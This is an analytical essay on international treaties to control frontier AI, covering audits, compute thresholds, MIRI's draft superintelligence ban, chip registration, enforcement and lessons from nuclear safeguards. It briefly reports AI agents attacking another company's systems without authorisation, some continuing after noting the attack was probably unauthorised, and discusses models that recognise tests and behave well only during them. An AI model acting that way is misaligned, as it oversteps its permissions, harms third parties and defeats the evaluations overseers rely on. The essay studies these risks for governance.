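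On 8 September 2026, researchers at Anthropic warned that rogue superintelligent AI could destroy humanity and put the odds in the double digits, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). Two weeks later, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They called for mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models reach certain capability levels. Nobody from the United States or China was among the first signatories.

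*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that at the UN that week, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then told the Security Council that they wanted international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

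Few of these requests would slow anyone down much. Aguirre went furthest, demanding that every country halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement. Common tests seem a modest request from the head of a company whose own researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of extinction. But he may have asked only for what he thought governments would accept.

In November, six governments and ten companies signed a declaration in Paris. The initial list of signatories in *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) includes France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or xAI. The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown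 mechanisms and that the French group CeSIA said the agreement lacked effective enforcement.

One useful feature of the declaration is that signatories promise to comply with safety standards throughout a model's life, which should include training. But the promise covers only standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so it adds very little in a country that has no such standards.

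### The conditional treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, has proposed a treaty under which signatory countries, including at least the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would decide when AI had reached that point.

Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Observatory, later developed a fuller version. Their treaty would regulate development above a compute threshold, ideally including military models and government laboratories. The institutes would set the threshold and revise it as algorithms improved. This is sensible because Heim and Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, and governments could hardly renegotiate a treaty that often.

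Earlier proposals set thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. A single A100 chip at full speed could perform 10²¹ operations in about five weeks, so enforcing the lowest threshold would mean tracking individual chips. At 10²⁵, inspectors could concentrate on large data centres, but a developer with better algorithms might build something dangerous without reaching the threshold.

Developers above the threshold would undergo three audits.

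| Audit | Who carries it out | What they examine | Does passing depend on control of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safety institutes or other public bodies | Dangerous abilities and behaviour, with at least partial access to the model's inner workings | Yes, unless the model is too weak to do serious harm |
| Security | Accredited private firms | Protection of the weights, the code and the buildings | Not for protection against thieves |
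| Governance | Accredited private firms | Risk procedures, emergency plans and staff attitudes to safety | No |

The governance audit is modeled on a practice in the nuclear industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visits plants, reads their procedures and interviews staff about how they understand the risks. Inspectors could do the same at an AI company without understanding its models.

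The institutes would approve how often models were audited during development. The length of the interval matters. OpenAI's agents left their first note on the shared service on 12 May and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, 60 days later. Inspectors who came every three months could have missed the whole episode.

### Whose inspectors?

A thorough audit needs access to the model's weights, which a company regards as its most valuable secret and a government may regard as a military secret. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect that safety institutes may be able to run the deepest tests only on models from their own country. Other countries would have to accept the results.

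Aviation works similarly, since most countries rely heavily on the safety certificate from an aircraft maker's home regulator. In March 2019, after two crashes, China and Europe grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the American regulator did. Other countries could see the crashes, but they might have no comparable evidence about an unreleased AI model. A government that wants its own companies to win also has a reason to interpret ambiguous test results in their favor.

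An international inspectorate could reduce this suspicion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would harmonise and monitor national rules, such as requirements for risk assessments, advance approval and reports on data-centre use. Scholefield and colleagues also see benefits in international inspections, but would have the safety institutes decide whether to pause a model and governments enforce the pause. A government that had promised to stop its own leading company would then have to keep that promise when it had the most to lose by doing so.

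Some earlier proposals would move the most powerful training runs into a single international laboratory and forbid them elsewhere. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a laboratory. They are right, since shared ownership might end a race between countries but wouldn't make an uncontrollable model safer.

### What counts as failing an audit

If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse or loss of control, the country where it is being built must pause its development. The Observatory's original version was stricter, because a warning would have halted all potentially unsafe training. That has the advantage of also stopping competitors, who may be only a few months behind.

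Scholefield and colleagues accept that nobody knows how to make evaluations of AI systems valid, reliable and comprehensive. Just rewording a question can change a model's score considerably. They quote the British institute's view that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

Tests are better at ruling out a danger than at confirming one. A model that can't answer questions about viruses probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that answers them well might still be little help to an amateur. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, wants tests decisive enough to persuade a sceptical politician. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether people without training could make a bioweapon with a model's help.

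Such a trial could work for misuse, because researchers can stop the participants before they make anything harmful. A trial for loss of control is much harder to design. An equally convincing test would give a capable model a real opportunity to escape, and if the model escaped, the test would have caused the harm.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to give affirmative evidence that a model is safe. Ideally, a developer would show that it understands how the model reaches its conclusions, though Miotti and Wasil concede that nobody can do this in practice. A developer might instead submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated limit. Scholefield and colleagues point to American nuclear regulation, where the goal is less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor's core.

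Confirming that figure with 95% confidence from operating experience alone would take about 30,000 years of reactor operation without an accident, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, and from the ways those failures could combine. An AI model has no separate parts with known failure rates, so a developer who wrote "one in 10,000" in a safety case would mostly be guessing.

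The treaty also doesn't say what happens if inspectors can't determine whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced it does not, but they require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. Inspectors may well be unable to establish either for a frontier model. The final text has to cover this case, and how it does so will probably affect safety more than the exact threshold.

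### Inspecting the work or the product

American international lawyers took up the subject in the autumn of 2026. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that warnings from technology executives require urgent international legal efforts. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit.

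The case for inspection is easiest to accept for facts about how a model was developed, such as how much computation a company used or whether a hacking test ran offline. But a developer can meet every such requirement and still produce a model that tries to escape.

The distinction also affects how urgent a treaty is. Governments that wait for a reliable test of safety may wait a very long time, but they could agree on offline testing and incident reports now. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) asks whether international law should govern AI at all. Some scholars whom Scholefield and colleagues review would start with shared standards and voluntary codes, because treaties take so long to negotiate and ratify. But a country that fears its rival will cheat has little reason to rely on a voluntary code.

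### Agents that would refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states agree on a treaty text and each deploy AI agents designed to carry out instructions except where doing so would breach it. For example, if two countries agreed that their agents would not attack each other's power grids, an agent would refuse a general's order to do so. The treaty would then hold without a court or an inspector.

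The proposal would let states make a credible promise without exposing everything their AI agents do. Governments often refuse ordinary monitoring because it might reveal military plans or intelligence methods. The agents could interpret the treaty under the usual international rules, or a special tribunal could settle disputes. The proposal would also hold a state legally responsible for what its agents did.

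This design depends on control more than any of the others. It works only if agents reliably put a legal text above the goal they are pursuing, and *Treaty-Following AI* makes its claims conditional on that being technically and legally feasible. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but others continued even though they had written that it was probably unauthorised.

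A state that wanted to cheat could easily remove the refusals from its own agents, as people already do with open-weight models, or keep a second set of agents never trained to follow the treaty. The other side would then need proof of which agents were running, which would require much of the intrusive monitoring that the design was meant to avoid.

The proposal covers only agents that states deploy, not those of private companies, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's tests. It could still be useful for agents that people can control, for example to enforce agreed restrictions on cyberattacks. It offers very little protection against an agent that nobody can control.

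### If inspectors cannot tell

Imperfect audits can still reduce risk. In a hypothetical example, 100 models cross the threshold and 10 of them are dangerous. Inspectors stop 8 of the dangerous models and wrongly stop 9 of the 90 safe ones. Of the 83 models that pass, 2 are dangerous, so the dangerous share falls from 10% to about 2.4%. That would be a great improvement if the danger were fraud or ordinary hacking, but two dangerous models may be enough to cause irreversible harm.

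If inspectors cannot distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, the result depends entirely on the burden of proof. A treaty that stops only models shown to be dangerous lets all 100 through, and their developers can say they passed an international inspection. If the treaty instead requires models to be shown safe, none get through and it amounts to a general halt above the threshold, although the governments that signed may have thought they were agreeing to something milder.

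More capable models make this worse if they recognise tests and behave well during them. The inspectors in the example might then catch 2 dangerous models instead of 8, with little change in their reports. The false sense of security can do harm, because a government that trusts the certificate may connect the model to systems it would otherwise have kept separate.

Still, the security and governance audits would be useful even if nobody could judge a model. So would the treaty's requirement that cloud companies report to governments how much computation each customer used, because this would show who was training the largest models.

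Chatham House (2026), a British institute for international affairs, recommends that governments set up back-channels like the Cold War "red phones" and that developers share more of what they know about their systems' failures. If an American company's agents attacked a Chinese bank, a call within the hour could persuade the Chinese government that the US government had not ordered the attack. The call could prevent a second, possibly larger disaster, though it would not stop the agents.

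A treaty could also limit how fast developers move beyond the scale of existing models, which is one way to interpret Guterres's "pacing". The computation used to train frontier language models has recently grown fivefold a year, a rate that produces a tenfold increase in roughly 17 months. If governments allowed the largest training run only to double each year, the same increase would take 40 months. Inspectors would only have to certify the size of the run. People would have longer to notice problems in one generation of models before the next arrived, though this helps only if danger grows gradually and some signs of it appear in the smaller models.

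### Would the rules entrench American companies?

Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes Anthropic's September warning seriously, but cautions against using it to entrench the American laboratories or to escalate the rivalry with China. The worry is reasonable, since Anthropic has argued that a shortage of computing power is what limits Chinese laboratories, and has complained about loopholes in American export controls. A Chinese official could suspect that an international limit on computation would also serve to hold back Chinese laboratories. Belfield's design would do little to remove this suspicion, because it includes a non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips that builds on the American export controls.

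Audits also cost small companies proportionally more, though how much this matters depends on the threshold. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs at least $18 million, so a $2 million audit would add about a tenth. A run of 10²³ FLOP costs about $180,000, so the same audit would cost about eleven times as much as the training. A high threshold would therefore exempt most new companies, while a low one could leave only the largest companies able to compete.

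Supporters of a treaty can also offer something to countries that are behind in AI. Scholefield and colleagues suggest sharing the benefits of AI with countries that join, and creating regional safety institutes for those that lack their own. They also discuss a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues under which certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. These restrictions would help enforce the treaty, and Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties on trade and finance with enforcement mechanisms have worked better than most. But if the United States largely wrote the standards, weaker countries would have to accept American terms or face the restrictions.

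Who runs the institution therefore matters. China formally proposed an international AI organisation in July 2025. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, builds on that initiative and argues for a treaty-based body that would monitor safety, help transfer technology and prevent the concentration of AI capabilities. Such a body would answer the complaint about entrenchment better than any adjustment of the threshold. However, spreading the technology can conflict with safety. If nobody can control a certain kind of model, giving more countries the means to build it increases the number of places where something can go wrong.

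According to Axios, American critics have the opposite fear, that any move to slow companies in the United States could give China an advantage. Either fear can be justified, depending on the rule. Limits on chips favour whoever already has the most, while a pause that binds only American developers helps developers in other countries. A treaty that bound both countries equally would ease both fears, although it would still tend to preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it took effect.

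Even on equal terms, each country would have to trust the other's judgement about which models are safe, and neither has a test that would justify much trust. A ban on training any model above a certain size would be simpler, because inspectors would only have to find out whether anyone is training one.

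## The draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published the full text of a draft treaty with notes on each article, titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable, potentially for decades, while people kept using the AI they already have. The researchers consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They also argue that nobody, including a regulator or an international standards body, knows how to align an advanced AI with human values, so they see no point in inspecting such a system and then approving it.

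*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already suggested a worldwide ban on training above an agreed amount of computation. The MIRI draft also includes a register of chips, limits on research and rules for the use of force.

### What countries would have to forbid

Article I forbids members to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test an AI for that ability, so the draft limits the computation used in training and presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence.

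| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |

The ban applies to training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Grok 4's training used about 500 times that much computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were already above the limit in mid-2025. Many of these have public weights, so the draft doesn't try to stop people from using them, but it would prohibit heavy retraining. A technical body could permit runs above the limit for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

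Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose a low figure partly to leave a margin for better algorithms.

### What sixteen chips can do

A limit on training works only if the authorities know where the chips are. The draft gives countries 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and move it into a facility open to inspectors. Owners keep their chips and can still run permitted models. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would have to register.

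One H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second, so sixteen perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶. Training never uses a chip's full speed. At 40% of it, the cluster performs about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and needs:

- about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10²² FLOP;
- about 160 million seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues assume a faster number format and 50% utilization, so they estimate that an unregistered cluster would take 7.3 days to reach the training size that requires approval and two years to reach the size that is banned. Under either set of assumptions, the cluster's owner could secretly finish a run that needed approval, but a forbidden run would take years. The draft's cluster-size threshold therefore protects the ban much better than it protects the monitoring of smaller runs.

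A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that the authorities could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Under their timetable, 16-chip clusters would be registered in the second year, although the treaty text allows only 120 days.

Ten hidden clusters of this size, working together, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months instead of five years. The draft forbids owners from linking them and restricts research on training across scattered sites. Computing power is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the $500,000 cluster would cost about $68,000 after five years, and far more people could afford one.

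The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% use, it would reach the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 minutes. Occasional inspections would be useless there, so the draft requires continuous on-site monitoring.

### How fast a fixed threshold weakens

The draft assumes that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a dangerous ability that takes ten times the permitted computation today would fall within the limit in about two years.

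This estimate now looks too slow. It comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only the first stage of training. A month after the draft appeared, its lead author, Aaron Scher, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, Scher tracked the least computation any of these models had used to reach it. That amount fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. Scher's forecast for the next year was about 20-fold, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a smaller fall of several times a year, possibly ten or more.

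| Yearly fall in the computation needed | How long a tenfold margin lasts | Time until a model like Grok 4 fits under 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (the draft) | 25 months | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold (possible, according to Epoch AI) | 12 months | 2.7 years |
| 20-fold (Scher's forecast) | 9 months | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold (Scher's highest measurement) | 7 months | 1.5 years |

Governments could respond by lowering the threshold. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could do this immediately in an emergency, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Governments would also have to register smaller clusters. At Scher's rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² about eighteen months later, and an unregistered cluster could finish that in 18 days. To make the same ability take five years again, governments would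 have to register clusters a hundredth of the draft's size limit, or about a sixth of one H100, which would mean monitoring home computers.

Algorithmic progress might slow under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain may come from the growth of training runs rather than from a steady flow of new ideas. If so, a cap on training would itself slow progress. Some of the recent gains probably also come from distillation from larger models, and under a halt there would be no new larger models to distill from. Progress under a halt might therefore be less than 20-fold a year, but nobody has observed a halt, and a treaty that lasts for decades can't be based on the assumption that progress will slow.

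### Limits on research

The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. The restricted research covers better ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them. The technical body would decide which of this work to forbid and which to allow under monitoring. Members could not fund, teach or publish the forbidden research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

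Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no way round it. Gradual progress would erode the threshold, and a single discovery could do so overnight. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. (Barnett also helped to write the draft.)

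The proposal cites as a precedent the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The precedent is also weaker than it looks, because a physicist with a bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium, which is very hard to get. Someone with a much better training algorithm might need only the chips that the treaty lets people own without registration.

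It helps that few people do this work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could keep in touch with a group of that size, interview its members and pay them to do something else. Governments could also punish them, and the notes suggest that countries consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. But the limits would affect many more people, since the largest AI conferences draw about 70,000. A student who finds a cheaper way to train a medical model may also have found a cheaper way to train a general one. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledged that benign AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work.

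### Control over chips and people

To enforce the treaty's main prohibition, a government has to know where the chips are, what their owners use them for and what a few thousand researchers are working on. Nobody has to be able to direct or stop an AI. The approach therefore still works if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can fully control a superintelligence, because no superintelligence would exist.

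Two provisions of the draft depend on understanding AI. The technical body can pause a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if the model shows worrying abilities, so the body has to be able to recognise them. The draft also lets people keep using existing models, which is safe only if those models cannot do much to help build a superintelligence. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models did not obviously seem capable of this. That assumption is weaker now that companies use models internally to help develop new ones. A law that limits what human researchers may do would achieve much less if an AI could do the research.

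The design also depends on the treaty taking effect before anyone trains a dangerous model. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights of the best open models, which take up about 1,000. So if the weights of a dangerous model leaked, people could run it on clusters too small to require registration. Deleting the model would not reassure a rival government, because nobody knows how to prove that no copy remains.

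Barnett classifies the ways governments could lose the power to restrain AI by how reversible each one is. A country that refuses inspections can change its mind. Recovering hidden chips would be difficult. Once someone has found better algorithms or created a dangerous model, that is almost impossible to reverse, and nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance. Barnett concludes that governments should act early. This is reasonable for cheap measures such as tracking chips, but uncertainty about when that point will come is a weaker argument for an expensive halt, because the same argument would have applied in 2020.

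### Two governments in charge

The United States and China would form the Executive Council, and other countries could join later. The council would appoint the head of the technical body, who would run the system day to day. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Neither could loosen the limits without the other's agreement, which would protect the halt if the government changed in one of them.

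Other members would have much less say. The council could amend the treaty by itself, and the amendments would bind every member. It could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. A country such as India or Brazil would give up the right to build advanced AI under rules that two rivals could rewrite. In return, it could keep using AI chips and get access to AI infrastructure. Such countries would probably prefer China's proposal for an international AI organisation, in which every country might have a say.

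Enforcement goes through several steps:

1. A member that suspects another of cheating asks for an explanation. The other must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days.
2. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the council can investigate and order an inspection.
3. If it finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, members may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by computer, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

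In an emergency, a member could skip the earlier steps. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would then review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. But because the council decides by consensus, it could hardly condemn an attack by the United States or China without the attacker's agreement.

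### Costs and objections

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would mean forgoing useful AI, hurting companies and financial markets, and giving up America's lead. They also concede that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments could abuse the powers they would gain over computers and researchers.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, is mainly concerned about the benefits that would be lost. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, he argues that the AI someone could use to design a virus could also design a vaccine against it, and that a ban would block both. He adds that self-driving vehicles could prevent most of the million or more road deaths worldwide each year, and that researchers across Stanford find AI is speeding up their work.

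The draft treaty exempts self-driving cars and medical AI, and scientists could keep the models they have. But they would lose the potentially very large improvements that better general-purpose models would bring.

Whether that is worth it depends mostly on the size of the risk. Suppose a halt removed a 10% chance of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, it would save an expected 800 million lives, as many as safer cars could save in about 900 years. If the chance were one in 10,000, a halt would save an expected 800,000 lives, fewer than safer cars could save in one year. Kaplan thinks the risk is far-fetched because computers have no goals beyond their instructions, and he says the AI in the Hugging Face incident was only carrying out its task. But nobody instructed OpenAI's agents to attack another company, so the incident is poor evidence that an AI will pursue its task only by permitted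 means.

Kaplan also objects that no test separates superintelligence from ordinary AI, and that a data centre could just as easily be streaming films as training AI. These are good objections to a law that only bans "superintelligence", but they have less force against the draft, which bans training above a measurable limit and puts inspectors in data centres.

Others would prefer a short pause in which AI systems work out how to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be capable enough, and more capable ones may not be trustworthy. That is a good reason not to rely on the plan, but it doesn't show that the halt has to last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that even a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially.

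Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal limits and openness as safeguards against abuse of the treaty's powers, and they argue that the present course carries a greater risk of abuse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close. But if it is far off or impossible, the new powers would have drawbacks and no benefit, and governments rarely give up such powers quickly.

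### Countries that refuse

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* adapts a slogan about guns: "if ASI is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it". Scher and colleagues agree that this would happen if only cautious countries stopped. In 2025 they thought that a Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause, and that a joint American and Chinese halt without worldwide enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years.

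Anyone who broke the treaty would need a lot of chips. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The draft would bar sales to countries outside the treaty. Chips that are already unaccounted for are a harder problem, since by the draft's estimate smugglers have brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Someone with 1,000 hidden H100s could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about a month, but would need 40 years to match Grok 4's training run with today's methods. The low limit therefore gives authorities time to find violators before they reach the frontier, as long as algorithms don't improve much.

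*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that some governments might be reckless enough to go ahead despite a ban, and calls for strict enforcement. Under the draft treaty, enforcement can extend to war. Scher and colleagues point to the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and to Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges. They say an explicit threat deters better than an unspoken one and is easier to limit.

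The legal basis offered for a strike is thin. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Countries outside the treaty would not have promised to accept a strike without retaliating, and some of them could have nuclear weapons. The threat is also weakest against the United States and China, which are the most likely to build a superintelligence. A strike on either could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. Their halt would last only as long as both believed that superintelligence was too dangerous to build.

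### How the halt could end

Scher and colleagues would lift the limits once alignment researchers had spent years successfully solving problems, experts agreed that their methods worked, and strong controls on misuse were in place. They also suggest that any further development take place in a project under global supervision, but they leave the details open. But researchers would collect their evidence on models below the threshold, and methods that work on those may fail on a superintelligence. If Yampolskiy is right, the conditions can never be met and the treaty would be permanent.

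Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how comparable treaties end, including those on nuclear weapons, warships and the ozone layer. None of them stated what success would look like. They mostly set rules for a country that wants to leave early.

The United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty that limited missile defences, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries have also broken treaties without leaving them. Several broke the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in spirit or outright, before Japan gave notice to end it. No country has used the exit clause of the Biological Weapons Convention, but Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, admitted that his country had violated it. A halt on AI could probably survive a few members quitting openly better than one large member cheating, because after an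 open exit the others would at least know who had stopped complying.

Finke recommends a different design from MIRI's.

| | MIRI's draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | 5 years, then 2 more if the members agree |
| Who decides when to relax the limits | The United States and China, by consensus | The members, on conditions that a new organisation proposes |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 4 months |
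| What a leaving country must give up | Its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | Nothing specified |

The four months are based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty starts to build a large data centre. The fastest on record took about four months to build, so members would have time to respond before it opened. If no outside country could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the exit clause.

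The two proposals differ mainly in what happens if the members disagree. MIRI's draft continues the halt until both governments want to relax it. Under Finke's proposal, the halt could end after five years because one important member refused to extend it, and companies would spend the last year preparing to race. But countries that see no way to end a halt are less likely to sign, or may cheat. Finke's version therefore seems easier to agree on, though MIRI's would protect people better if it came into force.

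MIRI's exit clause requires a departing government to hand over its chips first, but one that left to build a superintelligence would be unlikely to comply. If the United States took back its largest data centre, it could repeat a training run of Grok 4's size in about ten days. Scher and colleagues recognise this danger. Destroying the world's AI chips would lengthen the delay to a decade or more, but people would lose the AI they use today. They also mention switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters, though they left these out of the draft.

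### The campaign for national bans

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They sketch a route in stages, starting with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. The two countries would then set up secure lines between officials and warn each other of large training runs. They would negotiate a ban and test ways of checking compliance only in the third stage.

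Andrea Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that the United States should prohibit superintelligence at home and make it national policy to prevent it everywhere, then work with other countries on a treaty. He says no country has an interest in a technology that could overpower its own security forces. In his view, a ban is enforceable today because advanced AI needs rare chips and data centres that use as much power as a small city, but better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years. The faster estimates of algorithmic progress support him on this last point. In September he urged governments, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), not to wait for "another warning shot".

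Miotti compares his plan to the control of nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. That record is encouraging, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan or North Korea from building a bomb. By his own account, even one superintelligence could be disastrous.

Legislators have begun to respond. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 members of the British Parliament had asked Andy Burnham to support a bill by the MP Alex Sobel, and that the government said a ban was not the right approach. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that his bill would cover AI people already use, because its sponsors describe existing systems as having the traits it forbids.

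A ban based on training computation would be clearer, but a country acting alone would struggle to choose the limit. If the United States alone adopted MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, American companies could no longer train anything close to their current models, while Chinese companies, a few months behind, could continue. A much higher limit would burden American companies less but also provide less protection, and better algorithms would soon make it less effective.

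Congress could avoid this choice by passing a ban that takes effect only when China adopts the same one. Such a law would show China that the United States was serious without giving up the American lead in advance. Once both bans were in effect, each government would want to know where the other kept its chips.

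## Nuclear inspection and the checking of an AI agreement

Governments have let inspectors from the IAEA, the UN-linked nuclear agency, check their uranium since the agency's first field inspection in 1962 (IAEA, 2022). This system, known as safeguards, is the usual model for checking an AI treaty. Inspectors cannot stop a country from building a bomb, but they try to discover a violation early enough for other governments to respond.

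### How inspectors account for uranium

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*).

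According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, a country first measures the nuclear material it receives, produces, ships or loses, and declares its holdings to the IAEA. Inspectors then count fuel rods and containers, take their own measurements, and compare the results with the declaration and the operator's records. Between visits, the IAEA relies on tamper-proof seals and cameras.

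The accounting works because uranium doesn't vanish. A tonne of natural uranium contains about 7 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in uranium bombs. If an enrichment plant takes in a tonne, and its product and waste together contain only 6 kg of uranium-235, inspectors know that a kilogram is unaccounted for. But no measurement is exact. The IAEA treats about 8 kg of plutonium as enough for one bomb. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs.

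How often inspectors visit depends on how fast a country could turn its nuclear material into a weapon. IAEA training slides give one month for material that is ready to use, such as separated plutonium, three months for material in spent fuel, and a year for material that needs further processing, such as natural uranium.

All of this concerns material that a country has declared. Since 1997, countries have also been able to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places so they can look for undeclared material.

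If a country breaks the rules, the IAEA's Board of Governors can refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. The agency itself cannot compel a country to do anything. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats this as a core weakness but acknowledges that governments designed the agency that way.

### South Africa and Iraq

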